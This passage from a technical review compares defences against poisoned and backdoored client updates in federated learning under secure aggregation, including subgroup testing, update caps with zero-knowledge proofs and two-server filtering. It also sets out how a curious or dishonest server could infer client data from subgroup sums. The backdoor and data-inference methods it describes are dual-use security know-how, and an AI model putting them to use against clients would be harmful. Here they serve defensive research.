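More surprisingly, Multi-Krum performed very poorly against the horse attack in the journal version, although it could compare single updates and the researchers gave it the exact number of attackers. Mislabelling one class evidently does not move a client's update far from the others. Measuring a model's errors can therefore reveal an attack that a distance-based rule misses.

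When attackers instead shifted every label by one to ruin the model, the geometric median did better. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, it kept overall accuracy at 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the threshold version, 71.7% for the counting version and 49.1% with no defence. The attack made malicious updates very different from honest ones, and clients had similar data. Both conditions favour a rule that follows the majority.

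### When unusual clients fail the test

In the skin-lesion experiment, the threshold version had a lower attack rate than the ideal server, which should not be possible if it removed only attackers. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that the threshold version also removed honest clients whose unusual data biased them towards certain diagnoses.

This is clearest in the run without attackers, where the model labelled 25.9% of melanomas as moles with plain averaging but only about 16% with either version of *FedGT*. Every client that the server removed in that run was honest. For the targeted attack, the group tests were wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% on CIFAR-10.

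The researchers present these removals partly as a benefit, because missing a melanoma is a serious error. But the server had selected groups by their accuracy on melanomas, so it favoured clients that recognise melanomas well. With five attackers, the threshold version lowered average accuracy across all diagnoses from 60.3% to 54.9%, so it seems to have improved accuracy on melanomas but reduced it on other diagnoses. The server could exclude a hospital with unusual equipment because its pictures differ from the server's 100 examples, even though the model needs such pictures to work for that hospital's patients.

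In further tests on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the threshold version still resisted three or five attackers better than the geometric median and Multi-Krum did, but it fell further behind the ideal server than it had with evenly divided data. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute the larger gap to their assumption that honest clients behave alike, and they call for a different test for uneven data.

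### What each design requires

| | *SAFELearning*, spread rule | *Meta-FL* with Krum | *FedGT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server compares | Coarse distances from the global model | Exact subgroup averages | Accuracy and main difference in weights |
| Reference for "normal" | Recent rounds | Majority of subgroups | Labelled validation data |
| Groups | Separate, hidden until submission | Random in each round | Overlapping, planned in advance |
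| Clients excluded | All members of suspicious subgroups, for that round | All but one subgroup, for that round | Flagged individuals, for the remaining rounds |

*FedGT* can permanently exclude attackers after one test, and the test adds little overhead for a small consortium. Eight groups of four require 32 submissions instead of 15, which roughly doubles communication in that round only. However, because the groups overlap, the server can combine their sums to learn about smaller sets of clients.

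Testing only once also relies on attackers behaving consistently. Xhemrishi and colleagues focus on clients whose training data were poisoned before training began, which they consider the most realistic threat among established organisations. These clients cannot choose when to send honest updates. But an attacker that controls its own updates could send an honest one in the test round and attack afterwards. The researchers also suggest sharing the assignment matrix with clients for transparency, which would let colluding attackers see which groups they were in. *SAFELearning* tests every round and hides the groups until clients have submitted their updates.

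The other constraint is the size of the system. The exact method for working out who is malicious tracks up to 2^m possible sets of test results for m groups, which is 256 for eight groups and 4,096 for the 12 groups that Xhemrishi and colleagues used with 30 clients. The threshold version still performed close to the ideal server in that 12-group setting, but a system with 100 groups would need an approximation. Larger groups would also weaken the accuracy test, because one attacker supplies a quarter of the average in a group of four but less than 3% in a group of 37.

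### Repeating the test over several rounds

Repeated tests can correct chance errors. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) had already used this idea without special groups. The server selects different clients in each round and measures how much the round improves the model. If a round improves the model more than the previous one did, its clients each gain a point and the previous round's clients each lose one. Clients also lose a point if their round brings no improvement. Over many rounds, clients with poor data tend to get lower scores.

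In a small consortium, every client takes part in every round, so the server cannot compare rounds with different participants. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) solved this by applying the scoring to *FedGT*'s overlapping groups. The server compares each group with others in the same round and in neighbouring rounds, then adjusts the members' scores. The researchers also tested *FedGT* over several rounds, using a different planned set of groups each time. Repeating the test with the same groups had not helped.

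They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the server flags exactly the attackers and falls if it misses attackers or flags honest clients. These are the averages for five attackers among 15 clients:

| Method | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FedGT*, best single round | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| *FedGT*, several rounds | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
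| Group scoring, several rounds | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Angle of each client's update | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

A server that flagged all 15 clients would score 0.50. With uneven CIFAR-10 data, *FedGT* did no better than that, even over several rounds. Its single-round score of 0.58 with even data is also low, given how well the threshold version stopped the horse attack in the earlier experiments. Both results could hold if *FedGT* catches most attackers but also flags many honest clients.

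Group scoring worked much better on uneven data, probably because it accumulates many small comparisons instead of first classifying each group as clean or poisoned. In the uneven CIFAR-10 experiment, it even outperformed the check on individual updates, although that check needs information that secure aggregation hides. But with a single attacker in the same setting, its score was only 0.72 and varied widely between runs.

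*Detect & Score* leaves open how the server could choose new groups in response to earlier results. *SMTFL* (2025) suggests a simple way to do this. The server gives all three clients in a group the same score, based on how their combined update affected the model. It can place them in different groups in later rounds to find out which of them is responsible for the effect.

Every repetition gives the server more sums to combine. *Armadillo* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a server can infer client data from sums over many rounds unless it chooses the participants in each round carefully.

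*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) does not use subgroup sums. Each client has its own update and the new global model, so it can calculate the new model without its contribution and the previous model with only its contribution added. Clients evaluate these models on shared test data and report the results.

Since a client could exaggerate its own value, one of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' two scoring methods calculates each client's score only from the other clients' reports. They found that their scores improved the detection of misbehaving clients in experiments on medical images and CIFAR-10. But they assume that clients train honestly, report selfishly and do not collude. Attackers who coordinate a backdoor could also coordinate their reports, so the method is better suited to dividing rewards among known organisations than to stopping organised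 poisoning.

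## What do clients give up when subgroup aggregates are revealed?

Comparing subgroups gives the server sums that plain secure aggregation would withhold, and each sum combines fewer clients' updates. In a round with 1,000 clients, a single sum over all of them hides each update among 999 others. A subgroup of 37 hides it among 36 others, and the subgroups in *FedGT*'s main experiments hide it among only three others.

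If clients' values for a single parameter vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, then in a sum over 1,000 clients, the other 999 values together have a standard deviation of √999 ≈ 31.6. A client whose value is 3 above average shifts the sum by less than a tenth of that. In a sum over 37 clients, the other 36 values have a standard deviation of only 6, so the same client shifts the sum by half a standard deviation. Neither shift is strong evidence alone, but an update has many parameters, and a server testing for a particular pattern can combine the evidence from all of them.

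Subgroup sums also help the server narrow down whose data it has found. Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation so that the server could learn that somebody in a round had typed a certain word, but not who. With subgroups, the server knows that the person is one of 37 people instead of one of 1,000.

### How leakage changes with the number of clients

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured leakage as *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They proved an upper limit for a round in which each of N clients computes one gradient from B examples:

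C·d\*/((N−1)B) + (d\*/2) · log(N/(N−1))

Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and C is a constant that depends on the gradients. Both terms are roughly proportional to 1/(N−1), so going from 1,000 clients to 37 raises the limit 27 to 28 times. The limit also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If some clients pass their updates to the server, N counts only the others. With 100 such clients among 999, N is about 33 for a typical subgroup of 37.

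The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and one of its conditions excludes many common network designs. This makes the experiments important, although they used small models and at most 50 clients. With more than 20 clients, one round revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of CIFAR-10 photographs, and less than 2% for handwritten digits. But each batch held 32 photographs, so 5% is equivalent to the information in 1.6 photographs, and the total grew steadily from round to round. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 256 photographs reduced leakage on CIFAR-10 from about 12% to under 1%, again with more than 20 clients.

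In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct pictures from sums of clients' gradients. Each client computed its gradient from one picture, and the attack adjusted a guessed picture until its gradient matched the sum. The last column converts their logarithmic scores into a typical error per pixel.

| Clients in the sum | Score (decibels) | Error, as a share of the brightness range |
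|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 18.8 | 11% |
| 4 | 13.9 | 20% |
| 32 | 6.1 | 50% |

With 32 clients the attack failed, and a plain grey square would usually have been closer to the original than the reconstruction was. A subgroup of 37 is safe by this measure, but the sum of 37 one-picture gradients equals the gradient of a batch of 37 pictures, up to a constant factor. The peeling attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi works on larger batches than that if the network has a suitable first layer. A large subgroup therefore protects against some reconstruction methods much better than others.

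### Recognising an update the server already suspects

A server needs far less information to choose between two possibilities than to reconstruct a picture. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested a server that knows two updates a client might have sent and must decide which of them is in the sum. The server treats the other clients' updates as random noise and learns the noise's typical pattern by simulating the training.

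The experiments used sums of 60, 70 and 90 clients, a single training round and two very small models. The server could get both its false positive and false negative rates as low as 0.5% for a model with 210 parameters that predicts people's income bracket, and lower still for a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters. Adding clients improved privacy only marginally.

Their analysis explains why. If the sum of the other n clients' updates behaves like Gaussian noise, the two most distinguishable updates of a given maximum size are at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart, where d is the number of parameters. A server that is equally likely to mistake either update for the other is then wrong at most Φ(−√(d/n)) of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to a subgroup and to a whole round.

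| Parameters | Error rate, sum of 37 clients | Error rate, sum of 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | at most 0.8% | at most 32% |
| 7,850 | practically zero | at most 0.3% |
| 1.4 million | practically zero | practically zero |

Revealing subgroup aggregates could greatly reduce clients' privacy when the model is tiny, but with a model the size of Google's keyboard predictor, the full sum of all clients' updates already fails this test. By the same formula, that model would need more than 500,000 clients per round before the error rate could reach 5%.

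The test is a worst case because Ngo and colleagues searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair that was easiest to tell apart, and a real server would seldom know that a client had sent one of exactly two updates. Their result is compatible with the low percentages Elkordy and colleagues measured, because learning which of two updates a client sent reveals only one bit.

### *SAFELearning*'s case for showing only high-order bits

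*SAFELearning* reduces what clients give up by masking the low-order bits of each subgroup's total. Zhang and colleagues choose the cut-off R_H by comparing two ways the server could guess a client's parameters. It could use either the exact global average or the coarse average of the client's subgroup.

They rely on *Chebyshev's inequality*, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean. If σ is the typical distance between a client's parameters and the global average, the chance that a client lies at a distance of ε or more is at most σ²/ε². The derivation for a subgroup of n clients has three steps:

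1. The expected squared distance from the subgroup's own average is only σ²(n−1)/n, because each client pulls that average towards itself.
2. The server knows the subgroup's average only to within R_H/2. A client at distance ε from the server's reading is therefore at least ε − R_H/2 from the true average, and the chance of this is at most σ²(n−1)/(n(ε − R_H/2)²).
3. Setting this equal to σ²/ε² gives R_H = 2(1 − √((n−1)/n))ε.

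For n = 37, the square root is about 0.986 and R_H is about 0.027ε. R_H is close to ε/n, so smaller subgroups must be read more coarsely. It is 0.114ε for nine clients and 0.009ε for 111. Zhang and colleagues conclude that with this cut-off, the high-order bits reveal no more than the global model does.

That conclusion does not follow, because both expressions are upper limits on how often the server's guess is badly wrong, and a privacy guarantee needs a lower limit. If two servers are each wrong at most 10% of the time, one may be wrong 10% of the time and the other never, so equal upper limits do not establish equal leakage. The server receives the subgroup readings in addition to the global model, so together they must reveal at least as much as the model alone. The derivation also considers only a server that uses an average as its guess, not one that tests for a suspected update as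 Ngo and colleagues did.

The choice of ε is another weakness, because the two limits are equal at only one distance. In the tests with the outlier rule, the server saw the integer part of each number. If that means R_H = 1, the limits for 37 clients are equal when ε is about 37. Honest updates of magnitude 2, as in the earlier examples, are well within that distance. At any larger distance, the subgroup's limit is lower than the global one, which means more leakage by Zhang and colleagues' measure.

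The derivation also wrongly subtracts R_H/2 from a distance between whole parameter vectors, although R_H bounds the error in each parameter separately. With m parameters, the combined error can be √m times as large, so for n = 37 the second step gives no bound once a model has more than about 5,400 parameters. The protocol also applies the cut-off to the subgroup's total, although the theorem concerns its average.

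Hiding the low-order bits may still protect clients well in practice, because most parameters of a neural network are small fractions and their integer parts should reveal little about honest clients. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could infer client data from the disclosed bits. They prove that the protocol's messages reveal nothing beyond the permitted sums, since the messages can be simulated from those sums, but the proof does not limit what the sums themselves reveal.

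### Combining sums from different rounds

The argument for the cut-off covers a single round, but a server can combine sums from several rounds. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 3, 1 and −1 for one parameter, and these values stay the same for three rounds. The server sees A + B = 4 in the first round, B + C = 0 in the second and A + C = 2 in the third. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives 6, which is twice A's value.

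*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) showed that ordinary secure aggregation can also leak individual updates whenever the server picks a random subset of clients in each round. If clients' updates do not change between rounds, the server can work out every client's update after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients. Real updates do change, but they change less as the model nears convergence.

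Forming new subgroups in every round hinders colluding attackers, but it also helps a curious server separate individual updates sooner. If the same 999 clients take part in every round, plain secure aggregation always gives the server a sum over all of them, which never separates anyone. With 27 random subgroups, each round gives 27 sums, of which 26 add information because all 27 must add up to the global total. After 39 rounds, the server has up to 1 + 39 × 26 = 1,015 equations for 999 unknown updates. With 15 hospitals in three subgroups of five, the server could have as many equations as unknown updates after seven rounds. If the subgroups never changed, the server would get the same sums every time and could not separate a client from its subgroup.

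Partial disclosure makes these equations less precise. However, clients generate new masks in each round, so the errors are random and partly cancel when the server combines many rounds. Changes in the updates from round to round are probably the greater obstacle. In a system with millions of phones, the server also has few rounds to combine for each one, because it rarely selects the same phone again.

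Lam and colleagues showed that such calculations can work even if the server does not know who took part in which round. Their server worked this out from the sums and routine statistics on how often each client had trained in every ten rounds. It succeeded for up to 1,024 clients with artificial updates, and it recovered the participation record exactly in most settings with real training updates from 100 clients over 200 rounds. It could then estimate each client's average update and reconstruct pictures from it about as well as from a single client's update. A *SAFELearning* server does not need to reconstruct the participation record, since it already knows who is in each subgroup. But Lam and colleagues assumed that the server could keep the global model fixed while it collected the sums, which does not happen in normal training.

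Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, removed that assumption. Their server trains normally, so clients cannot detect the attack. It uses its own data, which are similar to the clients', to learn a linear formula that condenses an update into one or a few numbers, chosen to indicate whether a client's data include a particular record. Because the formula is linear, applying it to a sum of updates gives the sum of the clients' numbers. The server then solves for a few numbers per client instead of the thousands or millions in a whole update, which makes the errors much smaller.

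The researchers used the same method to identify clients that were trying to ruin the model. Subgroup defences face the same conflict, because a server that can use sums to tell which client is an attacker can also use them to learn about honest clients.

### Keeping clients together

So and colleagues proposed a defence in which the server divides clients into permanent batches of T members, who either all take part in a round or all stay out. The server can then never isolate fewer than T clients, however many rounds it combines. They proved that any selection scheme with this guarantee must use such batches.

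They tested the defence with 120 clients, batches of three, four and six, and a target of 12 clients per round. Larger batches leave fewer possible combinations of clients (about 91,000 for batches of three, but only 190 for batches of six). They are also more likely to be ruled out by a missing member. Although each client was unavailable between 10% and 50% of the time, batches of three or four allowed almost as many clients to take part as random selection did. When clients had similar data, the models were also about as accurate. Permanent groups of 12 gave the strongest privacy but the worst accuracy.

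A server that compares subgroups could use the same idea by always placing the same batch of four clients together. But attackers in one batch could then discover over time that they always share a subgroup, and a batch of four gives each client little privacy.

### Overlapping groups

When groups overlap, the server can add and subtract their sums within a single round. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that *FedGT* protects clients only as well as secure aggregation over r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients in any such combination.

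In their example with five clients, group 1 contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains clients 2, 3 and 5. Every combination of the two sums involves at least three clients, so r = 3. Adding the third group from the earlier table (clients 1, 2 and 3) improves detection but lowers r to 2, because subtracting its sum from that of group 1 leaves client 4's update minus client 3's.

In the main experiments, r can be at most four, because the server sees the sum of each four-client group directly. Xhemrishi and colleagues present this as a trade-off between privacy and security. The group test runs in only one round.

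The count of clients can be misleading, though. For example, as So and colleagues point out, 100 times one client's update plus another's involves two clients, but knowing this combination is almost the same as knowing the first client's update. The proposition also covers only the group sums. If, in the five-client example, the server removes client 1 and then securely adds up the remaining four clients' models from the same round, subtracting group 2's sum from this total leaves only client 4's model.

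### What a dishonest server could add

Apart from fixing the model, the servers described so far follow the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server that breaks the protocol can learn about individual clients' data no matter how many updates it adds together, even if the cryptography is perfect. As Kerkouche and colleagues explain, such attacks manipulate the global model so that the target's update becomes large and the others' become small. A sum over 1,000 clients then protects the target no better than a sum over 37.

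Clients can prevent this with cryptographic checks on the model they receive, but these checks require extra computation. The check that *SAFELearning* offers after each round covers the subgroup assignment but not the model.

### What differential privacy would change

*Differential privacy* limits what the sums reveal. It adds random noise so that changing one client's contribution changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee holds even if the server already suspects a particular update. *FPLIER* (2026) describes differential privacy and secure aggregation as complementary, but it uses only secure aggregation and looks for settings that seem safe through experiments.

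Each client could add enough noise to protect itself even if everyone else were malicious. According to *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021), deep networks trained with that much noise are not useful. With secure aggregation, clients can split the noise between them. If a sum over n clients needs noise with standard deviation s, each client only has to add noise with standard deviation s/√n.

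Clients must add more noise when subgroup sums are revealed. To protect only the global sum over 999 clients, each client adds noise of 0.032s. To protect every 37-client sum equally, each adds 0.16s, which raises the noise in the global sum from s to √27·s, about 5.2 times as much. Every further round also weakens the privacy guarantee unless clients add more noise. Kerkouche and colleagues note that companies are reluctant to use differential privacy when only a few of them train together, because there are too few clients to compensate for the loss of accuracy.

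Differential privacy also requires a limit on the magnitude of each client's update, because noise of a fixed size can hide only a contribution of limited size.

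## Would it be better to limit every client's update?

The server can also set a cap, M, on magnitude and reject any client's update that exceeds it, without looking for subgroups that stand out. If an honest client's update is too large, the client *clips* it, multiplying every entry by M and dividing by the update's magnitude. With a cap of 2.5, the update (3, 4), which has magnitude 5, becomes (1.5, 2), which points in the same direction but is half as long.

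### What a cap guarantees

If *a* attackers each send an update of magnitude M or less, their updates add up to at most aM, which they reach by all pointing the same way. Averaging multiplies this by η/N, so in one round the attackers can move the model by at most

ηaM/N

This holds whatever training method the attackers use, and the server does not need to know who they are.

Suppose 999 clients take part, η = 1, honest updates have magnitude 2, the cap is 3, and the attackers want a shift of magnitude 0.5. A single attacker can move the model by at most 0.003 per round, and 27 attackers by at most 0.081. Reaching 0.5 in one round would take 167 attackers.

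Attackers who return every round can still build up a shift of 0.5 gradually. If honest training undid none of the shift, 27 attackers would need seven rounds and one attacker would need 167. To keep the shift from 27 attackers below 0.5, honest training would have to undo about 16% of the accumulated shift every round.

A cap also protects small groups less well, because each client's capped update is divided by the number of clients. With ten hospitals and the same cap, one attacker can move the model by 0.3 per round.

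### Early tests of clipping

Sun and colleagues tested caps on update size in 2019, using handwritten digits and 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model read sevens written by 30 chosen people as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those sevens, which earlier experiments had not allowed. Attackers made up either 3.3% of clients, with one in every round, or 0.33%, with one in every tenth round. The attackers knew the cap and trained backdoored updates small enough to stay within it even after being enlarged.

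With one attacker in every round, a cap of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. By the formula above, it limited the attacker to a shift of 0.1 per round. A cap of 5, which allows 0.17, did not stop the attack by itself. Adding a little random noise to every parameter then weakened the backdoor further at little cost in accuracy. This was less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee usually requires. (The text gives 0.025 as the noise's variance, but the plot labels it as the standard deviation.)

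These results come from one dataset, and Sun and colleagues warned that their attack might not be the best possible one under a cap.

### Choosing the cap

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested newer attacks that adapt to the cap, including Neurotoxin and Anticipate. They used similar handwriting data, with 30 clients per round, and CIFAR-10, with 40. The table shows how well different caps worked against backdoors that affect common inputs, such as ordinary sevens.

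| Effect of the cap | Handwriting | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped an attack in a single round | 4 | 5 |
| Stopped one attacker present in every round | 1 | 5 |
| Too loose to stop that attacker | 10 | 30 |
| Tight enough to slow honest training | 0.1 | 1 |

The right cap depends on the model and the data, and it changes during training because honest updates shrink. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the cap at 1.5 times the median magnitude that clients report. This stopped the attacks without slowing training. The caps ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for handwriting and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10.

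Attackers can lie about their magnitudes, but if 27 of 999 clients report enormous values, the median moves only from the 50th to about the 51st percentile of the honest values.

Larger numbers of attackers overcame the cap. On handwriting data, the backdoor almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% of each round, but it worked more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it worked that often only when attackers made up 50% of the clients. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a cap can leave an attacker who manipulates its update with little advantage over one who only poisons its data.

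Backdoors on rare inputs were much harder to stop. With the median-based cap in place, an attacker present in every round reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on handwriting data and 500 on CIFAR-10. The success rate for backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10%. Adding a small pattern of pixels to common images made them behave like rare ones and let the attack succeed. A single-round attack failed even on rare inputs.

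Lycklama and colleagues consider this acceptable in large systems, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part so regularly. That argument does not apply to a consortium whose members take part in every round.

*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker that keeps returning, and describes caps and added noise as methods that only slow a backdoor down. In the defence it proposes, the server trains the global model on unrelated images before each round to occupy the neurons that a backdoor would otherwise use. The server does not have to identify poisoned updates, so this approach could complement a cap.

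### Proving that a hidden update obeys the cap

Under secure aggregation, the server can ask clients to clip their updates but cannot see whether they did. Each client must therefore supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that its update is within the size limit without revealing anything else about it.

One method uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, while no negative number is. The client does the following:

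1. It converts its update to whole numbers and commits to them.
2. It subtracts the update's squared magnitude from M², writes the difference as four squares, and commits to the four numbers.
3. It proves that the squares of all the committed numbers add up to M².
4. It proves that these numbers are too small for the arithmetic to wrap around.
5. It proves that the committed update is the one it submitted for aggregation.

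For the update (3, 4) and a cap of 6, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11, which equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². For a cap of 4, the difference is 16 − 25 = −9, which can't be a sum of squares because it is negative. But if numbers wrapped around at 23, −9 would become 14, which equals 3² + 2² + 1² + 0², and the oversized update would pass. The fourth step prevents this. Without the fifth step, a client could prove that one update was small and submit a different one.

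Some systems prove a cap on each entry of the update instead of on its overall magnitude. An entry-wise cap of B allows a magnitude of up to B√m for m parameters. With 262,144 parameters, √m is 512, so a cap of 0.01 allows a magnitude of up to 5.12. If honest updates have a few large entries, a cap loose enough to allow them also lets an attacker send an update of much larger magnitude by making every entry large.

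### What the proofs cost

With the *RoFL* system, clients can prove that their updates obey either kind of cap. For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating the proof took about two and a half minutes on a 16-core cloud machine and eight minutes or more on a two-core machine. The client sent 51 MB for the entry-wise cap or 75 MB for the cap on magnitude, compared with about 1 MB without any protection. The server needed about 20 seconds per client. For 1,000 clients, that is more than five hours on one machine, but the server can split the work across many machines.

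Lycklama and colleagues cut the time a client needs for the entry-wise proof from 154 seconds to 9 by checking only a random sample of entries. They assumed that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the entries over the cap. Under that assumption, I calculate that checking about 3,700 entries would miss an attack only once in 100 million attempts.

A change to a single entry would escape those checks almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues believe such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) objects to a similar shortcut in another system because a large change to one or a few entries can corrupt a model.

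*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce a cap or any other check on a hidden update. With 100 clients, 10 of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a digit classifier that was as accurate as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. Clients verify one another's updates from secret shares, so traffic grows with the square of the number of clients.

Bell and colleagues reduced the traffic by letting a client commit to a whole update with a single 256-bit value. Their comparison covers an entry-wise cap, 1,000 clients and 262,144 parameters, with up to 5% of clients malicious:

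| System | Data sent per client |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB |
| *ACORN*, detection only | 1.0 MB |
| *ACORN*, with removal of cheaters | 1.4 MB |
| *RoFL* | more than 51 MB |
| *EIFFeL* | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

The client still needs up to 80 seconds of computation for an update of about this size. In the detection-only version, a cheating client can also make the whole round fail. The other version finds cheaters and removes their updates, but it needs more exchanges between clients and server, typically 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients.

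*Armadillo* needs only three rounds of communication. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and gives shares of the key to a committee of about 500 clients. The members add up their shares, which lets the server decrypt the sum of the updates but not any individual update. The server drops clients whose proofs fail and completes the aggregation without them. In simulations with 1,000 clients, each aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the version of *ACORN* that removes cheaters.

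*Armadillo* is meant for small models, however. A client needed about 15 seconds for 16,000 parameters. If the time grew in proportion, a client would need over 20 minutes for Google's keyboard model, which has 1.4 million parameters. *Armadillo* also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

None of these proofs rules out a poisoned update, because an attacker who trains on poisoned data and stays within the cap can produce a valid proof.

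### Filtering hidden updates with two servers

Two servers that do not collude can compare hidden updates without asking clients for proofs. *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) proposes a system in which each client splits its update into two random-looking shares, one for each server. The servers jointly count how many bits differ between each pair of updates. They exclude clients whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean, without learning who those clients are. They also add noise to the result for privacy.

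This does not cap the size of a client's update, and the number of differing bits is a poor measure of magnitude. In four-bit binary, 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in all four bits, while 0 (0000) and 8 differ in only one.

Clients send almost nothing extra, about 0.4 MB for 100,000 parameters. The servers do most of the work and exchange 7 GB for 100 clients. Chandran and colleagues state that this traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, but their figures only double between 50 and 100 clients. In one passage, they describe the figures as traffic per client, which would explain the doubling but make the total for 100 clients about 100 times larger.

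Heavy traffic between servers is common in such designs. In a similar two-server setting, Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023), in *SAFEFL*, found that traffic increased about 16-fold when they replaced a plain average with a rule that compares updates against a trusted reference.

The evidence that *FLiPD* stops backdoors is weak. When 20% of clients planted a backdoor and enlarged their updates, its accuracy on handwritten digits was 89.6%, compared with 90.7% for plain averaging. The results do not include how often the backdoor worked. When attackers instead mislabelled their training data, *FLiPD*'s accuracy fell to 68.8%, compared with 77.2% for plain averaging.

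The system also needs two operators who will not collude. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on discussions with companies, that organisations have struggled to arrange this.

### Caps and subgroup comparison side by side

| | Cap with proofs | Subgroup comparison in *SAFELearning* |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers tolerated | No sharp limit, but influence grows with their number | Works best with fewer attackers than subgroups |
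| Honest updates lost | None, but long ones count for less | All those in discarded subgroups |
| What the server learns | The global sum, and that each update obeys the cap | The global sum and a coarse total for each subgroup |
| Client's computation | Seconds to minutes | Under a second in the 27-subgroup test |
| Small persistent attacks | Limited to a known rate | Usually missed |

Discarding every contaminated subgroup loses far more honest updates than clipping does. With 27 attackers in 27 subgroups, it removes about 63% of them. In the handwriting experiment of Sun and colleagues, a cap of 2 would have shortened only about 10% of honest updates in most rounds, without changing their direction. Clipping can still disadvantage clients with unusual data if their updates repeatedly exceed the cap.

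The cap is clearly better for privacy because the server does not need any subgroup totals. Setting the cap from the median requires clients to report their magnitudes, but Lycklama and colleagues consider that a marginal loss of privacy. Subgroup comparison requires fewer resources, which may make it the better choice for models with millions of parameters.

A server that sees exact subgroup averages could also clip those averages, which requires no proofs. If it limited each of 27 averages to magnitude 0.5, one attacker could move the model by at most 0.5/27 ≈ 0.019 per round. That is about six times the maximum under a client cap of 3, because the attacker can use its whole subgroup's allowance. Aramoon and colleagues tested a version of this rule in *Meta-FL* and found it weak.

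### Using both

A server could run secure aggregation with proofs separately in each subgroup and then compare the totals. Combining proofs with *SAFELearning*'s partial disclosure would be harder, because clients would also have to prove that they had correctly shortened the masks between subgroups. None of the papers described here tests either combination.

Once every client obeys a cap, a single attacker has little effect on its subgroup. Under the same assumptions as before, with honest updates of magnitude 2, k attackers who send identical updates at the cap multiply the squared magnitude of an n-client average by

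1 + (k²r² − k)/n

where r is the cap divided by the honest magnitude. For a cap of 3 and subgroups of 37, the average becomes longer by these amounts:

| Attackers in the subgroup | Increase in the average's length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 37% |

The averages of honest subgroups vary by about 8% under the assumptions used earlier, so the comparison would miss lone attackers and most pairs, but it could detect three or more working together in one subgroup. With 27 attackers, only about two of the 27 subgroups typically contain that many, and discarding those two would leave most of the attack in place.

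The comparison would therefore be more useful as an alarm than as a filter. Attackers who stay just below the cap produce valid proofs in every round, so the server cannot detect them from the proofs alone. If several subgroups repeatedly had unusually long averages, the server could tighten the cap, lower its learning rate or investigate the clients those subgroups had in common.
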